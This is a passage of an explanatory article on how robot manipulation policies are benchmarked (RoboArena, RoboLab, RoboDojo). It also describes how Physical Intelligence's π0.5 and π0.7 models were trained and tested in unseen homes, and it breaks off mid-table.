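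The order at the top was uncertain for another reason. RoboArena gives a team one comparison of its own policy for each comparison it runs for others. Chris Paxton, a roboticist who used to run a household robot competition at Meta, reports in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* (It Can Think!) that some teams often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. If a team abandons comparisons that are going badly for a policy it recognises, the remaining results are biased. RoboArena now marks policies with few comparisons, and confidence in Spirit's lead was low when Paxton wrote.

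DreamZero and Cosmos3-Nano-Policy are world action models. Unlike VLAs, they build on a model trained to predict video, and they predict both how the scene will change and how the robot should move. Videos show how a cloth folds or a cup tips over, which captions and still images mostly do not, and the hope is that this knowledge will carry over to unfamiliar objects and movements. The DreamZero paper makes this claim in its title, *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*.

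Their high rankings on RoboArena are good evidence that the approach can compete with VLAs in new scenes, but it needs more computing power. DreamZero has 14 billion weights and runs on two GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while π0.5 has 3.3 billion weights and needs little more than 8 gigabytes.

### RoboLab's simulated tasks

Real comparisons accumulate slowly. Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna called evaluation "the bottleneck" at a 2026 workshop, as Paxton (2026) recounts, because it takes so long to tell good policies apart. RoboLab, run by NVIDIA, uses a simulator instead. It has 120 tasks, largely picking up and placing objects, and most policies attempt each one ten times. These are some of the standings in early December 2026:

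| Policy | Type | Success, all tasks | Success, complex tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | Language-model agent | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | World action model | 36.8% | 25.3% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 28.0% | 13.5% |
| DreamZero | World action model | 25.7% | 14.1% |
| π0-FAST | VLA | 15.5% | 2.9% |
| π0 | VLA | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| PaliGemma with bins | VLA | 3.4% | 0.0% |

NVIDIA reports that the rankings correlate strongly with RoboArena's. In the table, FAST beats flow matching and flow matching beats bins, as in the first RoboArena results. Cosmos3-Nano-Policy is also ahead of DreamZero, as it was on RoboArena in June. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* tested eight policies in another substitute for real trials, a model that generates video of what each movement would do. Its scores agreed even more closely with RoboArena's, with a correlation of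 0.989.

Such correlations show that a simulator ranks policies in roughly the right order, but a policy with 28% success in RoboLab may not succeed 28% of the time in a real kitchen. Policies with similar scores are also hard to rank. The 2.3-point gap between π0.5 and DreamZero is within the margin of error for 1,200 trials each, and DreamZero's lead on complex tasks is one extra success in 170 trials.

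Unlike the policies below it, the top entry, AMP1, is a language-model agent, meaning a general model that controls the robot through software tools instead of producing each movement directly. It also receives depth images, which π0.5 does not. The correlation with RoboArena covers only policies with scores on both, so it may not hold for agents like AMP1.

In October 2026, 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* described a simulated test of four leading general language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They beat specialised robot policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four trailed a specialised policy called Paimon at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. In one task, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the instructions mentioned the handles.

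### RoboDojo's low scores

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a much harder benchmark, with 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones for two-armed robots. The simulated tasks test generalisation, memory, precision, long sequences and unfamiliar instructions. The real tasks include inserting a charger, hanging mugs and packing a backpack.

The policies trained on demonstrations recorded for the benchmark, usually 100 per task, so this is not a zero-shot test. The real trials also use a fixed workspace with standard lighting, and an evaluator restores the same layout for every policy. Unfamiliar rooms therefore can't explain the low scores:

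| Test | Best policy | Best success rate | Expert people steering the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 8.8% | 76.0% |
| Real robots | π0.5 | 12.8% | 100% |

The human operators' scores show that the robots can physically do the tasks. The operators had over 1,000 hours of experience in the simulator and 1,500 on the real robots, and had helped to record the training data.

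One part of the simulated test does bear on new places. For 12 tasks, half of the trials take place in the standard scene and half in scenes with random backgrounds, lighting, target objects and up to 25 pieces of clutter. These are the average scores out of 100, with partial credit:

| Policy | Standard scene | Randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 22.0 | 1.6 |
| Spatial Forcing | 21.3 | 7.0 |
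| π0.5 | 20.9 | 5.8 |
| X-VLA | 17.9 | 3.0 |

The first three policies scored almost the same in the standard scene, but the one with the best overall score in simulation kept only 7% of its standard score in randomised scenes. Spatial Forcing, which adds training in 3D spatial understanding to π0.5, lost the least of the four, but its score still fell by two thirds. The demonstrations for these 12 tasks all came from the standard scene. The only varied scenes in the benchmark's training data were in 100 recordings of unrelated pick-and-place movements, which is very little variety compared with DROID. The earlier experiments on training places would lead us to expect this drop, although the wider pre-training of π0.5 did not prevent it.

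On tasks with no demonstrations, which require the policy to apply familiar skills to new instructions, no policy succeeded more than 1.7% of the time, while the expert operators succeeded 79.8% of the time.

### How a policy can lead and still fail

A ranking compares policies only with one another, so the top policy may still fail most tasks. If one policy solves 5% of tasks and another solves 1%, the first solves a task that the second fails with probability 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495, and the reverse happens with probability 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095. Ignoring ties, the first wins by odds of about 5.2 to 1, a lead of 287 points on the Elo scale. Two policies with success rates of 99% and 95% have the same odds and the same gap in points, so the rating alone can't show which pair is reliable enough to use in a kitchen.

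RoboArena's evaluators may also prefer one policy when both fail. In one comparison, neither policy put a cloth on a screwdriver as instructed, but one won because it dropped the cloth near a banana beside the screwdriver. Preferences conflicted with progress scores in 11% of comparisons, often because one policy moved more decisively. These preferences give useful information about quality, but they also mean that a policy can gain points without completing a task.

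Success rates also depend on the choice of tasks. Evaluators learn little from tasks that every policy completes, so they have a reason to choose harder ones as policies improve. The top success rate on such a benchmark can stay low while policies get much better at ordinary tasks. An average can also hide how unevenly successes are spread across tasks. On RoboDojo's real robots, π0.5 succeeded in 23 of 180 trials, and 11 of those successes came from two tasks, stacking bowls and standing bottles upright.

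Cosmos3-Nano-Policy was second on RoboArena in June but fails about 63% of RoboLab's tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra, a general language model that OpenAI released in November 2026, ranks first in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines many robot benchmarks into one index. Its odds of outscoring π0 on the same benchmark are about 100 to 1. The top language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, a test on real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model use.

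The index is rising fast. The leader's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. Playground calculates that after another year the best system would complete about nine in ten of those tasks at the recent pace, or about a quarter at the slower pace. Three months is a short basis for a one-year projection, but the gains are large enough that the success rates in these rankings may soon be out of date.

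## π0.5: cleaning homes that were not in the training data

The versions of π0.5 in these rankings control arms that stay in one place. Physical Intelligence built the original model, announced in April 2025, for wheeled robots that tidy kitchens and bedrooms. That is a bigger job than DROID's short tasks, because the robot has to drive across the room to a shirt on the floor and work out what to do next when told only to "clean the bedroom". Black and colleagues describe their system as the first learned policy to do long household tasks in entirely new homes. They also tested whether more training homes help a single policy do many tasks and follow instructions, which the pouring and pavement studies could not test.

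The team used two similar types of robot. Each has two arms with two-fingered grippers, mounted on a lift above a base that can roll in any direction. Each wrist has a camera, and there are two more between the arms, one facing forwards and one backwards. The policy sets the target positions of the arms, grippers and lift and the speed of the base, 18 or 19 numbers in all. No separate program plans a path or checks for collisions, so the policy has to handle the layout of a new room by itself.

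### What went into the training

Physical Intelligence had about 400 hours of recordings of these robots doing household tasks in about 100 homes. Black and colleagues doubt that recording in more places would ever be enough to cover the many situations that can arise in a task like cleaning a kitchen, so they combined these recordings with five other data sources.

| Source | What it contains | First stage | Second stage |
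|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robots in homes | About 400 hours of household tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed arms in homes | One or two arms on a surface or stand, in a wider range of homes | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory data | Many tasks and many types of robot | Yes | No |
| Subtask labels | Short descriptions of each step in the robot recordings | Yes | Only for recordings from varied environments |
| Web data | Image captions, questions about images, and the locations of objects | Yes | Yes |
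| Spoken coaching | A person telling a robot what to do, step by step | No | Yes |

Fixed arms are lighter and easier to transport than mobile robots, so the team could take them to more homes. The laboratory data adds tasks instead of places. Some resemble household chores, such as clearing a table, while others, such as grinding coffee beans, have little to do with tidying. The laboratory data also includes Open X-Embodiment, so Xing and colleagues' remark that π0.5 largely avoids that dataset fits the second stage better than the first.

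In the first stage, 97.6% of the training examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing household tasks. This figure counts examples of every kind, including captions for web photographs. The second stage relies much more heavily on recordings from homes.

When data from different robots is pooled, the same numbers can mean different movements. Black and colleagues rescale the movements in each dataset separately and add zeros to the commands of simpler robots so that all commands have the same length. They also state in the prompt whether the numbers are joint positions or hand positions, which removes one of the ambiguities in Open X-Embodiment.

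To make the subtask labels, people divided the recordings of longer tasks into steps and described each step in a few words, such as "pick up the pillow". The model learned to write the label and make the matching movements. It also learned to draw boxes around the relevant objects in the image before writing the label.

In spoken coaching, an expert user watches a robot running the learned policy and tells it which step to do next, and the user's choices become training data. This resembles DAgger, in which an expert labels the right action in situations that the policy has reached by itself. Here the expert gives words instead of movements, which is much less work than controlling two arms and a base.

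### Two stages of training

The model starts from a vision-language model trained on web data. In the first stage of training, which lasts 280,000 steps, it learns to predict everything as tokens, including words, bounding box coordinates, and movements compressed with FAST.

The second stage, of 80,000 steps, adds a smaller network that produces movements by flow matching, so the robot doesn't have to generate them token by token. The model then minimises a sum of two penalties:

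$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{tokens}} + \alpha\,\big\lVert (\epsilon-\mathbf{a}) - v_\theta(\mathbf{a}_\sigma, \mathbf{o}, \ell)\big\rVert^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tokens}}$ is the usual language-model penalty, which is large when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. The second term is the flow-matching penalty, where $\mathbf{a}_\sigma$ is the demonstrated chunk $\mathbf{a}$ blended with noise $\epsilon$, and $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction of $\epsilon-\mathbf{a}$. The weight $\alpha$ is 0 in the first stage and 10 in the second.

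The second stage keeps the token penalty so that the model doesn't lose its ability to read and write text. It therefore trains on two versions of each movement at once, and the new network could learn to copy the answer from the tokens. To prevent this, the team blocks the new network's access to the tokens.

### Choosing a step, then doing it

When the robot is running, the model first writes a subtask and then produces movements for it. If $\ell$ is the overall instruction, $\hat{\ell}$ the subtask, $\mathbf{o}$ the observation and $\mathbf{a}$ the action chunk, then

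$$\pi_\theta(\mathbf{a}, \hat{\ell} \mid \mathbf{o}, \ell) = \pi_\theta(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{o}, \hat{\ell})\;\pi_\theta(\hat{\ell} \mid \mathbf{o}, \ell)$$

The first factor on the right is the probability of the movements given the subtask. The second is the probability of choosing that subtask, given what the robot sees and the overall instruction. The movements could also depend directly on the overall instruction, $\ell$. Leaving $\ell$ out of the first factor assumes that the instruction affects the movements only through the subtask.

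Suppose the instruction is "put the dishes in the sink". The model might give a probability of 0.7 to "pick up the plate", 0.2 to "pick up the cup" and 0.1 to "open the cabinet". If it outputs "open the cabinet", the robot will try to open the cabinet, because the part of the model that moves the arms isn't given the instruction about the dishes.

Because π0.5 chooses a subtask and then computes the movements for it, it can learn each job from data that would be useless for the other. A recording of a fixed arm picking up a plate teaches the movement, whatever the larger task was. A captioned web photograph contains no movements, but it can help the model recognise what needs tidying. The same network does both jobs, and chooses a subtask less often than it computes movements. It uses all four cameras to choose subtasks and all but the rear one to compute movements.

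### From 3 training homes to 104

To measure the effect of the number of homes, the team trained models with mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Repeating both stages for each model would have taken too much computing power, so the team pre-trained on the other robots' data, without any from mobile robots, and varied the number of locations only in post-training. The team post-trained each model for 40,000 steps so that every model would train on the same number of different samples. If the samples were spread evenly across homes, the 3-location model had about 35 times as much data per home as the 104-location model.

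All of these models, including the 3-location one, had already trained on recordings from fixed arms in many homes. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding more homes to that data. This effect is probably smaller than it would be for a policy trained without those recordings.

The tests took place in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. In the first test, each model had to put dishes in a sink, put an item in a drawer, put laundry in a basket and make a bed. Average task progress generally rose with the number of training locations. In the second test, the robot had to pick out a named object from five on a kitchen counter and put it in a drawer or sink. The instruction-following rate and the success rate both rose steadily with the number of training locations, and they rose faster for kinds of object in the training data than for new kinds.

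This extends the pouring and pavement results to a policy that does several tasks and takes instructions. The team fitted no power law, so there is no exponent to compare with the earlier ones. The experiment also can't separate the effect of new rooms from that of new objects, because each new home has its own crockery and clothes.

The 104-location model performed about as well as a control model that trained on the same sources plus data from the test homes. The similar scores suggest that most of the remaining failures have causes other than the unfamiliarity of the rooms, such as a clumsy grasp or a poor choice of next step, which recordings from the same room did little to fix. Unfamiliar places were still a major cause of failure for the pavement robots, which drove nearly twice as far before their first failure when they had local data.

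Equal scores can both be low, though. More recordings from the test homes might also have improved the control, so it was not a true upper limit.

The small number of trials also limits the comparison. The standard test had about 40 trials per policy, ten for each task. If scores typically varied by 30 percentage points from trial to trial, the margin of error on the difference between two policies would be about 13 points, so the test could not reliably detect a true ten-point advantage for the control.

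Black and colleagues conclude in their announcement that the recipe works with "relatively accessible amounts" of data from mobile robots. This is fair but incomplete, because the data from 100 or so homes was enough only when combined with much more data of other kinds.

### Why both baselines did much worse

The team trained two more models that skipped the other data sources in the first stage. One trained directly on data from the test homes, and the other on the mobile-robot recordings from all 104 locations. Both did significantly worse than the models trained on the full mixture.

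Training in a room doesn't prepare a robot for everything that can happen there, which helps explain the first baseline's result. A dish can lie at a new angle or slip from the gripper, and a policy with narrow training has few examples of how to respond. The pavement robots trained only on local data had similar trouble, although they failed by memorising the route.

The second baseline had to learn to drive, grasp, handle cloth and connect words to objects from only a few hundred hours of data, spread across 104 settings. The other data sources made an especially large difference here, where the model had no recordings from the test rooms. Lin and colleagues had found that 32 places were enough for a simple task, but each of their policies did only one task. For a policy that does many tasks, data from many homes may not be enough unless the policy has learned the basic skills from other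 data.

The comparison shows that the other sources matter, but both baselines also trained on far less data in total, so it doesn't show whether the variety of those sources or their quantity was responsible.

### Which data helped with which objects

The team also removed one source at a time from the full recipe and repeated the test with named objects. For familiar kinds of object, such as scissors, tongs and bowls, the particular items were new but similar ones had appeared in training. The unfamiliar ones were a funnel, a pill bottle, a grill lighter, an ordinary lighter and safety goggles. These are the results that Black and colleagues report:

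| Left out of training | Familiar: followed instruction | Familiar: succeeded | Unfamiliar: followed instruction | Unfamiliar: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| Web data | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| Laboratory data | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| Fixed arms in homes | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

Web data made no real difference with familiar objects but raised success with unfamiliar ones by 20 percentage points. Perhaps the model had already learned from the robot recordings to recognise familiar objects such as tongs, while the web data helped it recognise unfamiliar ones such as a funnel.

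The recordings from fixed arms in homes mattered most in every column. Without them, the robot chose the right unfamiliar object only a third of the time. Choosing at random from five objects would give 20%, and the team placed the target further away than the others so that reaching for the nearest object wouldn't work. Data recorded with different robots did more to help the mobile robot follow instructions than web images did. This makes it easier to cover more homes, because a small arm is cheaper to move around than a wheeled robot. Removing the recordings also removed their homes, objects and extra data, so the effect could come from any of the three.

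The gaps between the two rates may indicate what the robot learned from each source. Without the fixed-arm data, it chose the right unfamiliar object 33% of the time and completed the task 31% of the time, so it nearly always succeeded once it had chosen correctly. Without the laboratory data, it chose correctly 67% of the time but completed the task only 49% of the time, so it often failed even with the right object. This is consistent with the laboratory data mainly improving how the robot handled objects, though the difference comes from a single test with a handful of objects.

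The full model scored higher on unfamiliar objects than on familiar ones, but the familiar test averaged a drawer task and a sink task, while the unfamiliar test used only the drawer task. The higher score therefore doesn't show that unfamiliar objects were easier for the model to recognise. The table is useful for comparing models within a column.

The results for robot data were similar on whole household tasks. Removing either the fixed-arm or the laboratory recordings significantly reduced task progress, and removing both reduced it further. Removing web data made no statistically significant difference to the average, but it hurt performance on putting items in a drawer, which involves a wide range of objects.

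The original π0 and a version of it that combined FAST tokens with flow matching were trained on the same data from other robots, but π0.5 significantly outperformed both on the household tasks. In the tests with named objects, it followed instructions much better than the original π0 but only slightly better than the version with FAST tokens. Learning movements as tokens may therefore explain much of the gain in instruction following, while the subtask labels and web data helped more with the longer tasks.

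### Does the robot need to name its next step?

Black and colleagues tested the two-level design by changing how the robot chose its subtasks. They kept the part that moves the arms the same, except in versions that changed the training data. The full model did best, followed by a flat version that had trained on subtask labels but, when running, acted directly on the overall instruction without writing subtasks. A version that neither trained on subtask labels nor wrote subtasks did significantly worse.

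So most of the benefit came from the labels in training, and a smaller part came from having the model write out the next step while running. This may be because the labels teach the model to connect a general instruction with the movements that carry it out, and it can use this connection without writing out the step. Writing it out may matter more for instructions that are longer or less familiar than the ones in this test.

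The full model also outperformed a setup the team had intended as an upper limit, in which a human expert chose the robot's subtasks. The expert may have switched subtasks at worse moments or worded them in ways that suited the policy less well, or the difference may be chance, since there were only about ten trials per task.

Spoken coaching made up only about 11% of the examples of choosing subtasks on mobile robots, but the model performed significantly worse without it. Coaching probably adds examples of what to do after the policy's own mistakes, whereas ordinary labels describe what a skilled operator did in a recording that went well.

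Leaving out web data also made subtask choices significantly worse. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, read a description of the task and chose from a list of common subtasks, and it did worst. This shows that a general model of that time needed robot data to direct this policy well. Much newer general models now lead some of the robot rankings, so this result is a poor guide to how well they could do the same job.

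### Three real homes

The final test used a kitchen and a bedroom in each of three real homes that were not in the training data. The team ran both types of robot on three tasks, with ten trials of each task per home, or 90 in total. Each robot received a simple instruction such as "place the dishes in the sink", and the model chose the steps itself. Many of the tasks took two to five minutes.

The scores are task progress, using the same points as in the mock rooms:

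| Task | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Dishes in the sink (four dishes) | One for picking up each dish, one for putting it in the sink | 8 |
| Item in a drawer | One each for picking it up, opening the drawer, putting it in, and closing the drawer | 4 |
| Laundry in the basket (one garment) | One for picking it up, one for getting it into or onto the basket, one if it is fully inside | 3 |
| Making the bed (mock rooms only) | One for straightening the blanket, one for each of two pillows, and two more for neatness | 5 |

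Different outcomes can get the same score. A robot gets 50% if it puts two of the four dishes in the sink and ignores the others, or if it picks up all four and drops them on the floor. A robot that leaves a shirt hanging over the side of the basket gets 67%, though someone still has to push the shirt in. So the averages don't show how often a robot finished the job.

Black and colleagues report that the robots succeeded consistently at various tasks in each home, and that scores in the mock rooms were representative of those in the real ones. The second finding matters because the experiments on training locations, data sources and subtasks all took place in mock rooms. The comparison is rough, however, because there were only ten trials per task in each home.

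The homes, objects and layouts were new, but all four tasks appear in the training data, and the robots were the same types used to collect it. A new home can also be near a training home and have the same kind of drawers.

The team alternated between policies during testing, so that a change in the room or the robot would affect them all. Unlike the blind tests by Lin and colleagues, this doesn't prevent bias in someone who knows which policy is running. The team also removed episodes that ended early because of robot failures, time limits or other causes. If any of these ended early because a policy was slow, removing them would have raised that policy's average.

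The most impressive claim is that π0.5 can clean a whole kitchen or bedroom over 10 to 15 minutes. The scored trials cover shorter, separate tasks, so the evidence for the longer runs is mainly video. Black and colleagues report that the model does not always succeed on the first try and often makes mistakes, both in choosing steps and in moving. Unfamiliar drawer handles cause persistent trouble, some cabinets are physically hard for the robot to open, and it sometimes opens and closes a drawer several times while putting things away. The model also handles only fairly simple instructions, a limit that Physical Intelligence tried to address in a later model, π0.7.

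### Outside assessments

The paper appeared in the proceedings of the Conference on Robot Learning in September 2025, but the company ran all of the tests itself. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report from the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed what robots could do as of February 2026. They rated bedroom tidying as "validated in lab", largely because of π0.5, and noted that the robot often fails on the first try. That rating, two steps below full commercial use, means that robots have shown most of the necessary abilities in controlled settings with reasonable reliability.

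They rated kitchen cleaning lower, at "significant limits in lab", because no robot had done the whole job. They also suggest that a new location may be easier for a robot than a familiar object in an unfamiliar state, such as a plate with dried food on it or a nearly full dishwasher. The dishes-in-sink test would not reveal this problem, since a dirty plate goes into the sink the same way as a clean one.

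Outsiders can't easily repeat the home tests. According to Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)*, the documentation for a version of the model in an open-source robotics library, Physical Intelligence did not release the component that predicts subtasks. People who download the model have to give instructions directly to the part that produces movements, much like the flat version in the company's tests. That version came second, so the public model probably performs somewhat worse than the full system, particularly on tasks with many steps.

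## π0.7: open-ended instructions in unseen kitchens and bedrooms

π0.5 could tidy a home that was new to it, but it handled only fairly simple instructions, and its scored tasks all appeared in its training data. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe Physical Intelligence's attempt to loosen both limits. The model, which the company announced in April 2026, has about 5 billion weights and keeps the basic design of π0.5, in which the robot gets a short subtask and then computes movements for it. The main changes are a wider range of training data and a much more detailed description of each recording.

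### Labelling good and bad recordings

Developers often discard poor recordings, because a policy that learns by imitation copies whatever the recordings contain. But filtering takes a lot of work and throws away information. A recording of a failed attempt to fold a shirt still shows how cloth slides and what a half-folded shirt looks like. Ai and colleagues kept such recordings. Besides the usual robot demonstrations from laboratories, mock homes and real homes, their data includes clumsy and failed demonstrations, recordings from tests of the company's earlier models, and first-person videos of people doing tasks.

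A simple formula shows why mixing all this together is a problem. Let $m$ describe how well a recording went. A policy that receives only the observation $\mathbf{o}$ and the instruction $\ell$ learns a mixture:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{o}, \ell) = \sum_{m} p(m \mid \mathbf{o}, \ell)\; \pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{o}, \ell, m)$$

Here $p(m \mid \mathbf{o}, \ell)$ is the share of recordings of each quality. If four in ten recordings of a task contain a fumbled grasp, a perfect imitator will fumble about four times in ten. Flow matching can stop a policy from blending a good grasp and a bad one into something worse than either, but the policy will still choose the bad grasp as often as it occurs in the data. If $m$ is an input to the policy, the policy can learn the good and bad behaviour separately, and the user can ask for the good behaviour.

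π0.7 therefore trains on recordings with several kinds of label:

| Label | What it contains | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask | The current step in words, such as "open the fridge door" | People who annotate the recordings |
| Speed | The length of the recording in time steps, to the nearest 500 | The recording itself |
| Quality | A score from 1 to 5 | People |
| Mistake | Whether the robot made a mistake in this part of the recording | People |
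| Control mode | Whether the commands are for the joints or the hand | The recording itself |
| Subgoal images | What the cameras should show in the near future | Later frames of the recording, or an image generator |

In the paper's example, a robot is peeling vegetables. The subtask is "pick up the peeler", the speed is 8,000 steps, the quality is 5, there is no mistake, and the commands control the joints. Most of the company's robots receive 50 commands a second, so 8,000 steps would take 160 seconds.

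In training, the team randomly left out parts of this description so that the policy could later work with only some of them. They left out the speed, quality and mistake labels together in 15% of the examples, and each one separately 5% of the time. They included subgoal images in only a quarter of the examples because the network learned much faster with them, since given a picture of the near future, it only has to work out which movement leads from one image to the next. If every example had included such pictures, the network would probably have learned less from the words.

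### Asking for a good performance

At run time, the team sets the quality label to 5 and the mistake label to "false". It sets the speed to the 15th percentile of the lengths of that task's recordings, so the target is faster than about 85% of them. The subtask comes from a high-level policy or a person.

For tasks that need dexterity, the team also exaggerates the effect of the labels, with a technique called classifier-free guidance. As the policy turns noise into movements, it computes the direction of each step twice, once with the speed, quality and mistake labels ($\mathbf{v}_{\text{with}}$) and once without them ($\mathbf{v}_{\text{without}}$). It then moves in the direction

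$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{v}_{\text{with}} + \beta\,(\mathbf{v}_{\text{with}} - \mathbf{v}_{\text{without}})$$

with $\beta$ between 1.3 and 2.2. If one coordinate is 1.0 with the labels and 0.8 without them, and $\beta$ is 1.7, the result is 1.34. This pushes the robot beyond the labelled behaviour, away from the average of all the recordings. It works only because some of the training examples had no labels.

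Labels can't guarantee a good performance. Some recordings may have scored 5 because the shirt happened to lie flat, and asking for a 5 can't reproduce that. A task that nobody has recorded also has no recording lengths from which to take the 15th percentile, so somebody presumably has to choose a plausible speed.

### Generating pictures of the next step

An instruction such as "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the gripper should hold the handle. A picture of the gripper on the handle with the door ajar shows this. π0.7 can therefore take up to three subgoal images, one for the front camera and one for each wrist camera.

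Such pictures aren't available while the robot is working, so a second model, which Ai and colleagues call a world model, generates them. They built it from BAGEL, an openly available model with 14 billion weights that can understand, edit and generate images. Its inputs are the current camera images, the subtask, and the speed, quality and mistake labels. They trained it to generate the last frame of the part of a recording in which the robot or person did that subtask. They used only recordings with carefully timed subtask labels, because poor timing noticeably worsened the pictures. They also mixed in general image-editing and video data so that the model would not forget what it had learned from the web.

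While the robot works, the image generator makes new pictures whenever the subtask changes or four seconds have passed. Each set takes about 1.25 seconds on four high-end graphics processors, and the robot keeps moving while they are made. Generated pictures never quite match real camera frames, so π0.7 trained on many of them as well as on real frames from up to four seconds ahead or from the end of the subtask.

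The system uses two models because the image generator has learned from far more pictures and captions than any robot dataset contains. It may be able to draw a soup spoon even when the policy can't recognize one. The policy then only has to reproduce the picture of the gripper holding the spoon, though it will probably pick up the wrong spoon if the generator draws the wrong one.

### Fourteen scenarios in six unseen rooms

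The main test of instruction following took place in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. The team wrote 14 scenarios, each with a sequence of three to six instructions leading to a particular goal. The robot had to tidy and rearrange things, use furniture and clean up spills. The rooms were messy and there were many possible tasks, so the robot couldn't work out what to do just by looking around.

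The score was the percentage of all instructions that the robot followed correctly. π0.7 scored significantly higher than the earlier models π0.5 and π0.6. Ai and colleagues describe its score as high.

This tests language more broadly than the home tests of π0.5, which covered three tasks. The fourteen scenarios have three to six steps each, so they contain between 42 and 84 instructions in total. But the robot didn't have to choose the steps itself, as it did in the π0.5 tests, because a person had already divided the goal into steps.

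The score counts each instruction separately, so it can also be much higher than the share of scenarios the robot completed. A robot that succeeds on 80% of instructions would complete a five-step scenario without an error only about a third of the time.

π0.7 had trained on recordings of earlier models, so it might have learned from earlier tests in the same rooms. The team prevented this by excluding all recordings that its models had made during tests of generalisation.

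π0.7 differs from π0.5 in size, training data, labels and memory of earlier camera images, and any of these could explain why π0.7 did better. The team also didn't train a version of π0.7 on fewer homes, so the best evidence that more homes help a policy follow instructions is still the π0.5 experiment with 3 to 104 locations.

### The fruit on the largest plate

With so much training data, it is hard to know whether an instruction is new. "Put the cup in the sink" may well appear in the recordings. Ai and colleagues therefore wrote deliberately odd instructions for rearranging objects on an office desk and compared them with ordinary ones.

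π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all succeeded with the ordinary instructions, such as "pick up the spoon" and "put the spoon to the left of the fork". The odd ones asked for the biggest bowl, for whatever a person would eat soup with, and for "the fruit on the largest plate". For the last, the robot has to find the largest plate and pick up the fruit on it, even if there is other fruit on the desk. π0.7 did significantly better than the earlier models on the odd instructions, and better still with subgoal images.

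Indirect descriptions caused many failures in the open VLAs that Gao, Belkhale and colleagues tested, and π0.7 seems to have made real progress on this problem. The odd instructions called for movements as simple as the ordinary ones did, so the gain must come from working out which object the words referred to. The benefit from the subgoal images also supports this, since the image generator works out which object is meant and the policy only has to match the image.

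### Instructions that contradict the training data

Ai and colleagues also tested whether π0.7 would ignore its instructions and infer the task from the scene. They chose two scenes that each appeared with only one task in their data, and asked the robot to do a different task in each.

The first was clearing a table, or "bussing". In the recordings, rubbish always goes in the bin and dishes go in a tub. In "reverse bussing", the robot had to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. There were seven dishes and utensils and five pieces of rubbish, and the robot got a point for each one it put in the right container. A policy that sorted them as in the recordings would score 0 out of 12, and one that moved every object but chose the container at random would score 6 on average.

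*SC3-Eval* (2026), which studies whether generated video can replace real trials, describes a similar reversed task for π0.5. The workspace, the objects and the form of the instruction stay the same, and only the destinations change, so the robot needs no new movements and sees nothing new. The task therefore isolates whether a policy uses the words of the instruction, but it does not test whether the policy works in new places.

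The second habit was taking a plate of frozen food from the fridge to the microwave. The robot now had to move the plate from the microwave to the fridge, a task the team had never recorded. The scoring is less informative this time because four of the six points are for opening and closing the two doors, so a robot could in principle score 67% without touching the plate. The other two points are for taking the plate out of the microwave and putting it in the fridge.

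π0.7 made significantly more progress on both tasks than π0.5 and π0.6, which struggled. On the microwave task, though, success depended on the subgoal images. Here they did more than improve an already good result. A likely reason is that a closed fridge and a closed microwave look the same whichever way the food is going, so the images the policy sees early in the task fit its habit perfectly, and a few words have to outweigh them. A picture of the plate inside the fridge is much harder to reconcile with the habit. Ai and colleagues credit the image generator's web training, which lets it draw a scene from a description even if no robot has ever produced that scene.

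The result complements the experiments of Xing and colleagues, which used small, deliberately biased datasets. π0.7 overcame habits from a large and varied collection of data, where the same plates and doors appear with many other instructions. It is unclear whether the labels, the variety or the image generator was mainly responsible for the reverse bussing result, because the earlier models lacked all three in this form.

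### More recordings of lower average quality

Two further experiments changed the data on purpose. In the first, Ai and colleagues tested whether the labels really let a policy learn from poor recordings. The task was folding T-shirts and shorts from a laundry basket. The team rated the human demonstrations by speed and by the quality of the fold, and made four datasets:

- the best 30%
- the best 50%
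- the best 80%
- all of them

Each dataset contains the previous one, so the amount of data rises and the average quality falls. The team trained two policies from scratch on each dataset, one with the speed, quality and mistake labels and one without, eight in total.

With the labels, performance kept improving as the dataset grew, but without them the extra data could make the policy worse. The mixture formula predicts this. Adding poor recordings raises the share of poor behaviour in the data, and a policy trained without the labels copies it, while one trained with them can learn about cloth from all the recordings and still fold like the best ones.

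The experiment's design favours the labels, because the team sorted the recordings by the same qualities that the labels describe. Ratings would be less consistent in data from many companies or laboratories, where one team's 5 might be another's 3. The experiment also covers only one task, which was in the training data, and one policy per condition. It supports the idea that labels make poor data usable, but it isn't evidence about unseen rooms. On a wider set of dexterous tasks, including making espresso and building boxes, π0.7 also did worse without either the labels or the recordings of earlier models, mainly because it worked more slowly.

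The finding still matters for collecting data in many homes. Recordings from real homes are likely to be messier than those made by practised operators in a laboratory, and robots working in homes will also record their own failures. If labels make such recordings useful, teams can keep far more of what they collect, though people still have to rate the quality and mark the mistakes.

### Removing the most varied tasks

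The second experiment asked whether variety of tasks helps a policy do new ones. Ai and colleagues compared three versions of π0.7 on several short tasks for which they had collected no data:

| Version | Training data | Result |
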